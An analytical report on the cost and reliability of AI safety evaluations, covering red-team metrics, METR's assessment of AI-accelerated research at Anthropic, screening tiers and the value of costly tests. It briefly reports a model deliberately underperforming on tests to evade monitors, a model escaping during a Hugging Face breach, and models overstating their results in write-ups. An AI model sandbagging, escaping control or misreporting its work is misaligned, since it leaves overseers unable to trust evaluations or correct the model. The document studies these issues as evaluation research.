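Readers of an outside assessment may not get to see much of its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. When a committee of the British Parliament asked for the missing material, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December. White wrote that the information could speed up other developers, and accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify.

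Redaction on that scale can be avoided. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered four companies, which gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. That report concerned misaligned agents, while the later assessment concerned the speed of Anthropic's research, which competitors would particularly like to know about. Deep access therefore gives the public more to check in some areas than in others.

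A company could also supply evidence by planting faults for testers to find. If a team reports no real faults, that is useful evidence if it found nine of ten planted ones, but very weak evidence if it found only two. The company can publish the detection rate without describing the faults, so this works even when the details must stay secret. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, though, so the rate would probably overstate how well the team finds real faults.

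### Effort per finding as a trend

Red-team findings are difficult to turn into a growth rate. If testers found five weaknesses last year and ten this year, the new model may be worse, or the testers may have worked longer or become more skilful. The minimum a report needs is:

effort per finding = hours of testing ÷ number of separate weaknesses found

If the five weaknesses took 100 hours to find and the ten took 400, then weaknesses became harder to find even though the count doubled, because the average time per weakness rose from 20 hours to 40.

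The UK AI Security Institute found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested. But for certain kinds of malicious request, one model's safeguards took 40 times as much expert effort to get past as those of a model released six months earlier. Neither a record of whether each model had weaknesses nor an indicator of ability alone would have shown this improvement. The institute also found that safeguards vary between models, so a comparison of two is weak evidence of an industry-wide trend.

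Hours of testing per weakness found are an imperfect measure of a model's security because testers improve. Suppose last year's team needed 20 hours per weakness on the old model, and this year's team needs 10 on the new one. The new model is half as secure only if the testers' skill stayed the same. If this year's team also needs only 10 hours per weakness on the old model, the two models are equally secure and the whole change came from the testers. Keeping an old model available for this comparison would take few of a developer's resources.

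Even then, the change may matter for risk. If testers work twice as fast because they have better AI tools, attackers can probably get those tools too, and an old model becomes more dangerous without changing. But attackers gain nothing if the testers are faster because they have seen the company's records. Evaluators therefore need to report what access and tools the testers had, along with the hours they spent.

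The timing of publication can also affect a trend. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants assessors to allow time for fixes before they publish their findings. This protects users, but counting only the weaknesses still open at publication would understate how many the testers found, so reports should give both numbers.

### What depth costs, and whether two teams would agree

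Published cost figures mostly cover staff time. For its assessment of Anthropic, METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about half a person-year, compared with two person-years for Apollo's six people over four months. At an assumed $250,000 per person-year, the two projects would cost about $130,000 and $500,000, excluding computing. Both are well below the laboratory trial's $1.9 million, and METR's is below the cost of building a biology benchmark. But red teams have to redo much of their work for each new model.

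Smaller exercises can still be productive. One METR employee found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks of testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. If "several" means at least three, that is an average of a week or less per vulnerability.

The developer's engineers also have to set up access and answer questions. Anthropic once said that working with METR required "significant science and engineering support", but *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* complains that the company never explained why. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment beyond free tokens, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI beyond computing and facilities. This protects their independence, but someone else has to pay the wages, which limits how many such projects can run at once.

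Much less is known about whether two red teams would reach the same result. Agreement is worth measuring because it indicates how much both teams missed. Ecologists use the same idea to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two separate catches:

estimated total = first team's findings × second team's findings ÷ findings in common

Suppose one team finds 12 weaknesses and another finds 10. If six weaknesses are on both lists, the estimated total is 20. Together the teams have found 16, so about four remain. If only one is on both lists, the estimated total is 120, and about 99 remain. A reader with only one team's report couldn't tell these two cases apart.

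The formula assumes that the teams search independently and that all weaknesses are equally easy to find, but neither assumption is likely to hold. Two teams with similar training will tend to find the same easy weaknesses. This makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small, so the estimate is best read as a minimum.

OpenAI's programme could provide this comparison because it has several expert teams in one company at about the same time. As planned, though, each team has its own subject, which covers more ground but leaves little overlap. If two of the teams tested the same model on the same question for a few weeks without sharing their findings, the results would show how much a single team's findings depend on who did the testing.

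## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

METR's team went into Anthropic in August 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Developers had already published easily collected indicators of this speedup, such as the share of their code that AI writes, so people can now compare those indicators directly with evidence that takes more work to gather.

Research speed matters for risk because faster research leaves less time to prepare safeguards. Suppose a company expects a dangerous ability to appear in twelve months and needs eight months to build a filter for it. If research doubles in speed, the ability appears after six months, two months before the filter is ready. AI may also speed up work on the filter, but it speeds up the passing of laws much less.

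An error in estimating research speed compounds over time in forecasts of AI ability. Suppose the length of task that models can do doubles every eight months at the old pace of research. Over two years, it grows 8-fold at that pace, 23-fold if research runs 1.5 times as fast, and 64-fold if research runs twice as fast. A ministry that assumed 1.5 when the true figure was 2 would underestimate task length almost threefold by the end of the two years.

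### The cheap indicators

| Indicator | Latest value | Earlier values |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Over 90% at Anthropic, September 2026 | A majority in late 2025 |
| Code per engineer | Over 45 times the 2024 level at Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | 2.5, 5.8 and 8 times the 2021–2024 level in the three quarters before |
| Share of research and development led by AI | 26% at Anthropic, August 2026 | Under 1% in February 2026 |
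| Staff estimates of their own speed-up | About 12-fold at Anthropic, October 2026 | 4-fold in March 2026 |
| Merged capability index | 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 169 for GPT-6 Astra |

The latest code figures come from a securities filing that Infobae covers in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), and the earlier ones come from a note by METR researcher Kwa (2026). The two sets use different baselines and may count contributors differently, so the increase from 8 to 45 is not a reliable growth rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks similar quantities at OpenAI, including lines of code changed and experiments run.

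Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public follow the share of work led by AI. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026. Claude investigated how people carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's involvement on a scale from none to full autonomy. AI leads a task when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. None of the work was fully autonomous, but AI at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of it.

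A merged index combines many benchmarks into one score. *Over eight months of progress in two* points out that such an index doesn't saturate the way many single benchmarks do. The index measures ability, so its slope, in points per year, is the indicator of research speed. Epoch AI, which runs the public index, reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

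### What 90 per cent of the work implies

If AI does 90 per cent of the work, a company may seem to be working ten times as fast. Let *a* be the share of working time that AI affects and *s* the factor by which it speeds up that share. If everything else takes as long as before, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − a) + a ÷ s)

If AI makes 90 per cent of the work instant, the other 10 per cent still takes a tenth of the original total time, so output rises 10-fold at most. If AI makes that 90 per cent only ten times as fast, output rises 5.3-fold.

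Writing 90 per cent of the code may take researchers far less than 90 per cent of their time. Suppose it takes half, and they spend the other half choosing experiments, waiting for results and interpreting them. Then even if AI wrote that code instantly, output would only double.

The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but when code becomes cheap they write more of it. Kwa allows for this by starting from the amount of code people produce. In the simplest version,

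researcher speed-up = (growth in code output)^(share of time once spent coding)

If code output rises 8-fold and researchers used to spend half their time coding, the speed-up is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. This version assumes that extra code can partly make up for a lack of other research work. Kwa also tries higher and lower degrees of substitution, and at an 8-fold rise the answer hardly changes. Extending the same equations to a 45-fold rise gives a much wider range:

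| How well code can replace other research work (elasticity of substitution) | Researcher speed-up if code output rises 8-fold | Researcher speed-up if it rises 45-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly (0.5) | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Moderately (1) | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| Well (2) | 2.9 | 12.2 |

Kwa points out that the close agreement in the middle column is a mathematical coincidence that holds only near an 8-fold rise. Code output has therefore become less informative as it has grown. Both extremes in the last column are hard to believe, since the lowest would require researchers to write code about 550 times as fast and the highest would require them to spend 96 per cent of their time on it. Anthropic could narrow the range by finding out how its researchers divide their time.

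Lines of code also vary in value. In a trial METR ran in 2025, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If AI makes code for the same purpose 1.83 times as long, which is Kwa's central figure, an 8-fold rise in lines is equivalent to a 4.4-fold rise, and the researcher speed-up falls to around 2. People also use AI to write things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page that shows how a project's tasks depend on one another. Kwa's best guess for the speed-up at Anthropic in the second quarter was about 2.5.

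When researchers work faster, overall progress speeds up by a smaller factor because their experiments still need computing power. Under one formula that Kwa uses, making researchers 2.8 times as fast makes overall progress 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace of progress requires making them 3.5 times as fast.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks that researchers would have to work perhaps 10 times as fast to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes from better methods and from larger training runs. If training compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in researchers' work must be the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. Faster researchers also use up the easy ideas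 sooner, which raises the requirement further.

A true 12-fold speed-up of researchers would make progress nearly four times as fast by Kwa's formula, but only a little over twice as fast by Cotra's reasoning.

### What developers believed and what trials found

Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work have a poor record. METR's 2025 trial randomly assigned experienced open-source developers to do some tasks with AI tools and others without. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) says that tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster. They overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.4, since they believed it was 1.2 times their normal speed and it was actually 0.84 times.

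That trial tested models from early 2025. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), newer data suggest that AI now speeds developers up. METR could not reliably measure the speed-up because developers had begun to avoid working without AI. In a METR survey that Kwa mentions, engineers and researchers estimated that AI made them about twice as fast.

This reluctance could make a controlled trial understate growth in the speed-up from AI. Suppose AI does half of a developer's tasks 1.2 times as fast and the other half 4 times as fast. A developer who won't risk having to do the second half by hand will keep those tasks out of the trial, so the measured speed-up will be 1.2-fold. It will still be 1.2-fold if next year's AI does the second half 10 times as fast.

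Anthropic's figure of 12 has a weaker basis than either study. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the figure comes from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji, and that METR treated it as very loose evidence. The figure also describes people's own work, but a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

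METR measured the pace of progress more directly. It examined training compute, staffing, surveys, and the scores of released and unreleased models, and it interviewed employees. It did not try the unreleased models itself. It could compare them with public models using the date when most employees got access to each model.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

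The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

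A steeper trend is hard to distinguish from a single jump. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview found that growth had risen 1.86-fold if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28-fold if it began with the next model, Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a single jump at Mythos Preview could explain the results for public models alone. That explanation is untenable given the unreleased models, which continue the steeper trend. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But dprkay (2026), a forum user who redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one also fits quite well.

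Companies release models after a delay, so public scores fall further behind when progress speeds up. In Anthropic's analysis, scores rose 15.5 points a year before the change and 28.8 after it. At those rates, a three-month delay would leave public scores about 4 points too low before the change and 7 points too low after it.

METR is confident that training compute did not grow fast enough to explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current increase, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. By that estimate, if the pace has doubled, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

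Readers can examine the index but not much of the reasoning about causes. Anthropic redacted key intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in methods, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, which could have helped outsiders judge whether safety work was keeping up with capabilities.

### The August risk report

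METR also reviewed what Anthropic had told the public before the assessment. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is reached when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its August risk report, the company said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the report put the best estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

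A speedup of "less than 2" could be 1.1 or 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

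Readers can also miss growth when a company reports only whether it has met a threshold. Anthropic said in April that it was well short of a doubling due to AI, and in August that it had not reached one. On 10 November it said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models. Someone who recorded only "no", "no" and "yes" would have missed any rise between April and August.

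Anthropic's February report relied on a staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found the survey weak evidence because the sample was small and the answer options were coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR's larger objection was that the report overlooked how much research could speed up before AI automated all of it.

### Google DeepMind and a test of invention

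Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own research, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to an October report covered in Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). DeepMind's internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

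AI writes most of the code at both companies, but the pace of progress has roughly doubled at one and held steady at the other. "Most" could mean 60 per cent or 95, so the companies' shares of AI-written code may differ more than they appear to. Still, a high share is not enough to show that research has sped up.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, later said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This doesn't necessarily contradict the October report. If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI could be doing a lot of useful work just to keep progress at its old pace. The pace could also have changed since the report, or the index could have missed a change.

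In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI tested one of the hardest parts of research for AI by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they had already seen the method, so their results don't show whether models have become more inventive.

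AI could have doubled the pace of research at Anthropic despite its poor results at invention, because it can help test people's ideas even if it has few good ones of its own. One researcher there told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

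### Errors in level and growth

METR's rough estimate of a twofold speed-up is the best available reference point for Anthropic. The table treats each cheap indicator as if it measured the speed-up directly.

| Indicator | Error in level | Error in growth |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Too high: 90% suggests 10-fold | Too low from now on, because the share can rise by only about a ninth |
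| Code per engineer | Much too high: 45-fold | Probably too high |
| Share of work led by AI | Too low: 26% allows at most a 1.35-fold speed-up | Too high so far |
| Staff estimates | Too high for the company's progress: 12-fold | Unclear, because the March and October polls differed |
| Slope of the index, public models only | Slightly too low: about 1.7-fold | Unknown, because there is only one estimate since the trend changed |

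The share of work led by AI understates how much AI contributes because it leaves out tasks on which AI helps without leading. It probably overstates how fast that contribution is growing because it counts only tasks above a cut-off. If AI's contribution to different tasks follows a bell curve and rises steadily, few tasks pass the cut-off at first and then many pass it within a short time. An advance that raises the share from 1 to 26 per cent would, if repeated, raise it to about 85 per cent. The first advance multiplies the share by 26 and the second by about 3, although the two advances are the same size.

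There is good evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster than they used to, but much weaker evidence that the speed-up is still growing. METR's figures of 1.97 for the summer and about 2 for October are too close to show a trend. METR's judgement about causes is more suggestive. If the pace has been roughly double since late 2025 and AI accounts for more of the speed-up now than it did then, AI's contribution has grown even if the overall pace has not.

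*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that a doubling without faster growth in computing power rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power will hold research back. A shortage could still slow research later. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

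A second assessment could measure growth in the speed-up if it used the same method. With the same statistical precision as the first, it would have to find a pace about three times the old one before the rise from 1.9 was unlikely to be due to chance. Even then, benchmark saturation could hide some of the rise. METR notes that more and more of Anthropic's benchmarks are saturated, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to research are becoming harder to measure in public models too.

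## Deciding when the costlier measure is worth buying

Laboratory trials and assessments like METR's of Anthropic are too expensive to run for every model and every danger, so regulators and developers have to choose where to focus their effort.

Regulators can start from the principle of proportionality in European law, which requires any measure the EU imposes to be suitable, necessary and balanced. Mougan and colleagues apply these requirements to AI evaluations, drawing on workshops that the European AI Office held.

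### Suitable, necessary and balanced

An evaluation is suitable if evaluators learn enough from it about the risk. It is necessary if they couldn't learn at least as much from another evaluation with a lower burden. It is balanced if its burden doesn't clearly outweigh what they learn.

Suppose test A costs $10,000 and scores 40 for effectiveness, test B costs $40,000 and scores 60, and test C costs $50,000 and scores 55. A regulator can't justify test C, because test B is both cheaper and more effective. Tests A and B lie on what economists call the Pareto frontier, where a more effective test is always more burdensome. The requirement of necessity rules out every test off the frontier, and balancing means choosing among the rest. A single method can occupy many points, since evaluators can run it with more attempts or better tools.

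In practice, a regulator can't rank tests on a single scale of effectiveness. One test may be more realistic while another has more tasks, so the regulator has to judge which difference matters for the risk at hand. If the differences are negligible, only the least burdensome test counts as necessary.

Mougan and colleagues work through the case of an attacker who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three tests:

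| Test | What the model has to do | Burden | What evaluators learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Exploit planted flaws, with direct access to the relevant code | Low, with a simple setup and cheap runs | Failure is informative, but success is only weak evidence of risk |
| BountyBench | Carry out a wider range of attack tasks, in conditions closer to an expert's | Higher, with several systems to set up and more computing | How far the model gets, and how it fails |
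| CyberGym | Find and exploit flaws from a larger and more varied set | Apparently the highest | The most realistic and statistically reliable result |

All three methods are on the frontier, because each is more effective than the others at some level of burden. But the example includes no prices or effectiveness scores, and the final choice depends on what the paper calls "scientifically grounded normative judgment". A regulator can therefore use the framework to identify a wasteful test, but still has to decide how much a better test is worth. The frontier also depends on the model, so the regulator would have to redraw it as models improve.

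### Screening in tiers

A screening test is a cheap test that evaluators use to decide whether they need a costlier one. Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with simple prompts or multiple-choice questions and stopping if the model clearly fails. Evaluators move on to longer and more realistic tests if the result is unclear, the model does so well that the test is saturated, or there are signs of higher risk. In the software example, a regulator might require only HonestCyberEval at first.

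Screening saves money only if failing the easy test rules out danger. This is plausible for HonestCyberEval, because a model that can't exploit a flaw when given the relevant code is unlikely to find and exploit one in a large codebase. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that a model is dangerous, since a real attacker would have to find the relevant code first. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise says that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them doesn't establish that it has.

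A model can also fail a test because it refuses the question, has poor tools or runs out of tokens, none of which would necessarily stop an attacker. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tries to prevent this by testing a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best tools available. Even so, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, and a lower bound can't rule out greater ability. Evaluators who want to stop after a cheap test therefore need a safety margin, such as a pass mark well below the level that would worry them.

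A model could also fail a test on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when the company pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. Astra did this largely under instruction, and in other tests it broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Still, the finding weakens the case for stopping at an easy test, because the evaluator may be unable to tell whether a model that fails is incapable or pretending.

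The July break-in at Hugging Face shows what can happen when a developer leaves off a costly measure because it underestimates a model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model that escaped. According to Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. The monitoring examines every token and adds about 20 per cent to computing costs, so leaving it off weaker models saves money. In August OpenAI made it mandatory for reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the company underestimated a new model badly enough, it could still wrongly exempt that model from the requirement.

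### OpenAI's scalable evaluations and deep dives

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* divides tests of dangerous ability into two kinds. Scalable evaluations are automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chooses in advance to signal that the model may have reached a dangerous level. Deep dives are costlier investigations, such as expert red teaming, laboratory studies and assessments by outsiders. The April 2025 version explains that OpenAI can now improve models more often and with less training, so it needs tests that keep up. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the framework.

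Every model the framework covers goes through the scalable evaluations before release. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the results. It can decide that the model has reached a threshold, that it hasn't, or that a deep dive is needed. If all the scores stay below their indicative thresholds, the group may recommend no further action.

This resembles the tiers that Mougan and colleagues describe, but OpenAI also uses deep dives to check that the scalable evaluations still work. The framework mentions "periodic deeper dives" for this purpose but sets no timetable, and under the procedure for individual models, the group decides whether to order one. If the group ordered deep dives only after high scores, OpenAI would learn a lot about false alarms but very little about dangerous models that the scalable evaluations had missed.

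On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that early tests and expert assessments could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. The company immediately tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was hard to interpret because the model might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, with far fewer tokens, and it used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke through the defences of both. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached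 the Critical level.

Each step was more expensive than the last and resolved a doubt the previous one had left. OpenAI also added protection before it had the final answer. The case is weaker evidence about the opposite error, where a screen misses a risk, because Astra's scores were so high that almost any screen would have caught it.

### What a test is worth

The value of a test depends on how often its result would change a decision for the better. In a hypothetical example, a developer is about to release a model with a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model without safeguards does 100 units of damage. Safeguards cost 5 units and, for simplicity, prevent all the damage.

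With no test and no safeguards, the expected damage is 10% × 100 = 10. The developer does better by adding safeguards to every model, at a cost of 5.

A screen could lower that cost. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of dangerous models but also raises a false alarm for 20 per cent of safe ones, and the developer adds safeguards only after an alarm:

chance of an alarm = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27

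chance of missing a dangerous model = 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

expected cost = 0.27 × 5 + 0.01 × 100 = 2.35

The same calculation gives the other rows of the table, which leaves out the price of the tests themselves.

| Policy | Safeguards | Damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test, no safeguards | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| No test, safeguards on every model | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Screen that catches 90%, with 20% false alarms | 1.35 | 1 | 2.35 |
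| Same screen after its catch rate falls to 50% | 1.15 | 5 | 6.15 |
| Costly study that catches 95%, with 5% false alarms | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.20 |

The screen more than halves the expected cost while it works. If its catch rate falls to 50 per cent and nobody notices, the developer would be better off skipping the test and putting safeguards on every model. The break-even catch rate is about 62 per cent. The decline is also easy to misread, because the screen raises fewer alarms and the developer spends less on safeguards.

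The costly study saves 2.35 − 1.20 = 1.15 compared with a working screen, so the developer should pay at most that much for it. The study is worth more when the developer doubts the screen. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the screen's catch rate has fallen to 50 per cent, the expected cost of trusting it is 3.11, and the study is worth up to 3.11 − 1.20 = 1.91.

If one unit is $10 million, then a dangerous release does $1 billion of damage and the study is worth at least $11.5 million, about six times METR's estimate of what Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial cost. Although expensive, that trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. A developer who treated every statistically insignificant result from such a trial as proof of safety would have an expected cost of 6.8 units, even with a false alarm rate of only 5 per cent. A trial large enough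 to have an 80 per cent chance of detection would lower the expected cost to 2.6 units, still slightly more than with the working screen.

The value of testing also depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous in the first place:

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Best policy without a test | Screen | Costly study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 (no safeguards) | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 5.0 (safeguards) | 2.35 | 1.2 |
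| 50% | 5.0 (safeguards) | 7.75 | 5.0 |

At 50 per cent, even the costly study is worth nothing, because the developer does just as well by adding safeguards without it. Testing is most valuable when the answer is in doubt. As models become more capable, a developer may therefore reach a point where money is better spent on safeguards than on another study of whether they are needed.

### Who gets the costly test, and how long it takes

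A developer can save money by running the costly study only on models that the screen flags. If the two tests make mistakes independently, this policy costs 1.92 plus 27 per cent of the study's price. The best policy then depends on that price:

- below about 1.0, study every model
- between about 1.0 and 1.6, study only the flagged models
- above about 1.6, rely on the screen

The middle policy gives almost no protection against a failing screen. If the screen's catch rate drops to 50 per cent, the expected cost rises to 5.5, excluding the price of any studies, because the dangerous models that the screen misses never reach the second test.

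Delay can cost more than the study itself. Suppose the study takes three months and each month of waiting costs the developer 0.4 units in lost sales. The delay then costs 1.2 units, which is more than the 1.15 the study saves, so the study wouldn't be worth doing even if it were free.

The developer could instead release the model with safeguards and remove them if the study finds no danger. If the safeguards' cost and any damage are spread evenly over a year, the total is:

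- 1.25 for three months of safeguards on every model
- 0.53 for nine more months of safeguards on the models the study flags
- 0.38 for damage from dangerous models the study misses

This comes to about 2.15, which is 0.2 less than with the screen alone. At $10 million a unit, the study would be worth about $2 million, just above the estimated price of the laboratory trial. Developers of open-weight models don't have this option.

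These sums count only a study's value to the developer's next decision. The study may also help other developers, and regulators may learn from it whether a screen still works, so its value to the public can be much greater than its value to the company that pays for it. This is a reason to fund such studies publicly or to require them by rule.

### Calibrating a cheap indicator

The only way to learn a real screen's catch rate is to compare its results with those of a better measure. Calibration is the use of a costly measure's results to learn what a cheap indicator's values mean.

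When there are no results from expensive studies, expert judgement can be used instead. Murray and colleagues use benchmarks because uplift studies and red teaming are expensive, apply to one model and soon go out of date, and they have experts convert the benchmark results into probabilities. Each expert gives a best guess with a lowest and highest plausible value, discusses the estimates with the others and then revises them. A simulation combines the estimates into a range for the total damage.

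In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the same group (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They estimated that the AI of the time increased risk in seven of the nine, and that risk would rise significantly further once models could reliably do every task in the two benchmarks they used.

The experts' estimates spread further apart as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the conversion is least certain for the most capable models. Nine human experts estimated one scenario, and the researchers added language models as estimators to widen coverage. The language models predicted less risk than the humans, and the difference grew as the tasks got harder. If an agency replaced its human experts with language models partway through a series, its estimates would understate the growth in risk. Murray and colleagues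 advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

Real calibration data have to come from people or agents doing the costly task. Suppose uplift trials with three models find the following:

| Model | Benchmark score | People's success with AI, relative to without it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 1.2 times |
| B | 60% | 1.5 times |
| C | 80% | 1.9 times |

Uplift is about a quarter higher for each 20-point rise in the score, so a model that scores 90 per cent should provide about 2.1-fold uplift. If a trial finds 3.2-fold uplift, the old relationship no longer holds, and estimates for other recent models are probably also too low.

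Evaluators also need to choose the right models for the costly study. Studying only the models that a screen flags can mislead them, a problem medical researchers call verification bias. Imagine 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous, and the screen from the earlier example. When the screen works, it flags 270 models, of which 90 are dangerous. After its catch rate falls to 50 per cent, it flags 230, of which 50 are dangerous. An evaluator who studies only the flagged models will see the dangerous share fall from 33 to 22 per cent and may conclude that models are becoming safer, although 100 are still dangerous.

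It is cheaper to check a screen by running it on models that costly tests have already found dangerous than by studying models that passed it. Even with the failing screen, only about 6.5 per cent of the models that pass are dangerous, so evaluators would have to study roughly 45 of them to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. If the screen caught 15 or fewer out of 20 models known to be dangerous, that would suggest it had got worse, because a screen that still caught 90 per cent would do so badly only about 4 per cent of the time. Few models have been tested enough to be used this way, though, so evaluators may have to start with several versions of the same model.

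Another cheap method is to give new models the questions from an old study, such as those that novices asked in the laboratory trial. Suppose experts judged that 40 per cent of the old answers would have misled a novice, but only 10 per cent of the new ones. That would be good evidence that the old trial now understates uplift. It wouldn't show by how much, because a better first answer would have led people to ask different questions.

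Evaluators can also use runs with small token budgets to forecast results at large ones. For example, if a model solves 20 per cent of tasks with 1 million tokens, 25 per cent with 2 million and 30 per cent with 4 million, it gains 5 points with each doubling and should reach 50 per cent after four more, at 64 million. Evaluators can check this forecast by running a random sample of the tasks at 64 million tokens. If the model solves 65 per cent of the sample, the forecast was too low, and they should use larger budgets more widely. They need to repeat the check for each generation of models, since newer ones have gained more from large budgets in some areas.

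### Why correlation isn't enough

Medical trials that wait for patients to die or fall ill are expensive and take years, so researchers have long used cheaper surrogate endpoints, such as blood pressure or tumour size, that respond sooner.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed that drugs can improve a surrogate measure and still increase deaths. People who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. CAST tested whether this saved lives. Researchers first confirmed that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to a drug or a placebo. In the results published in 1991 for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, 63 of 755 patients on a drug had died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo, which means the death rate was more than twice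 as high on the drugs.

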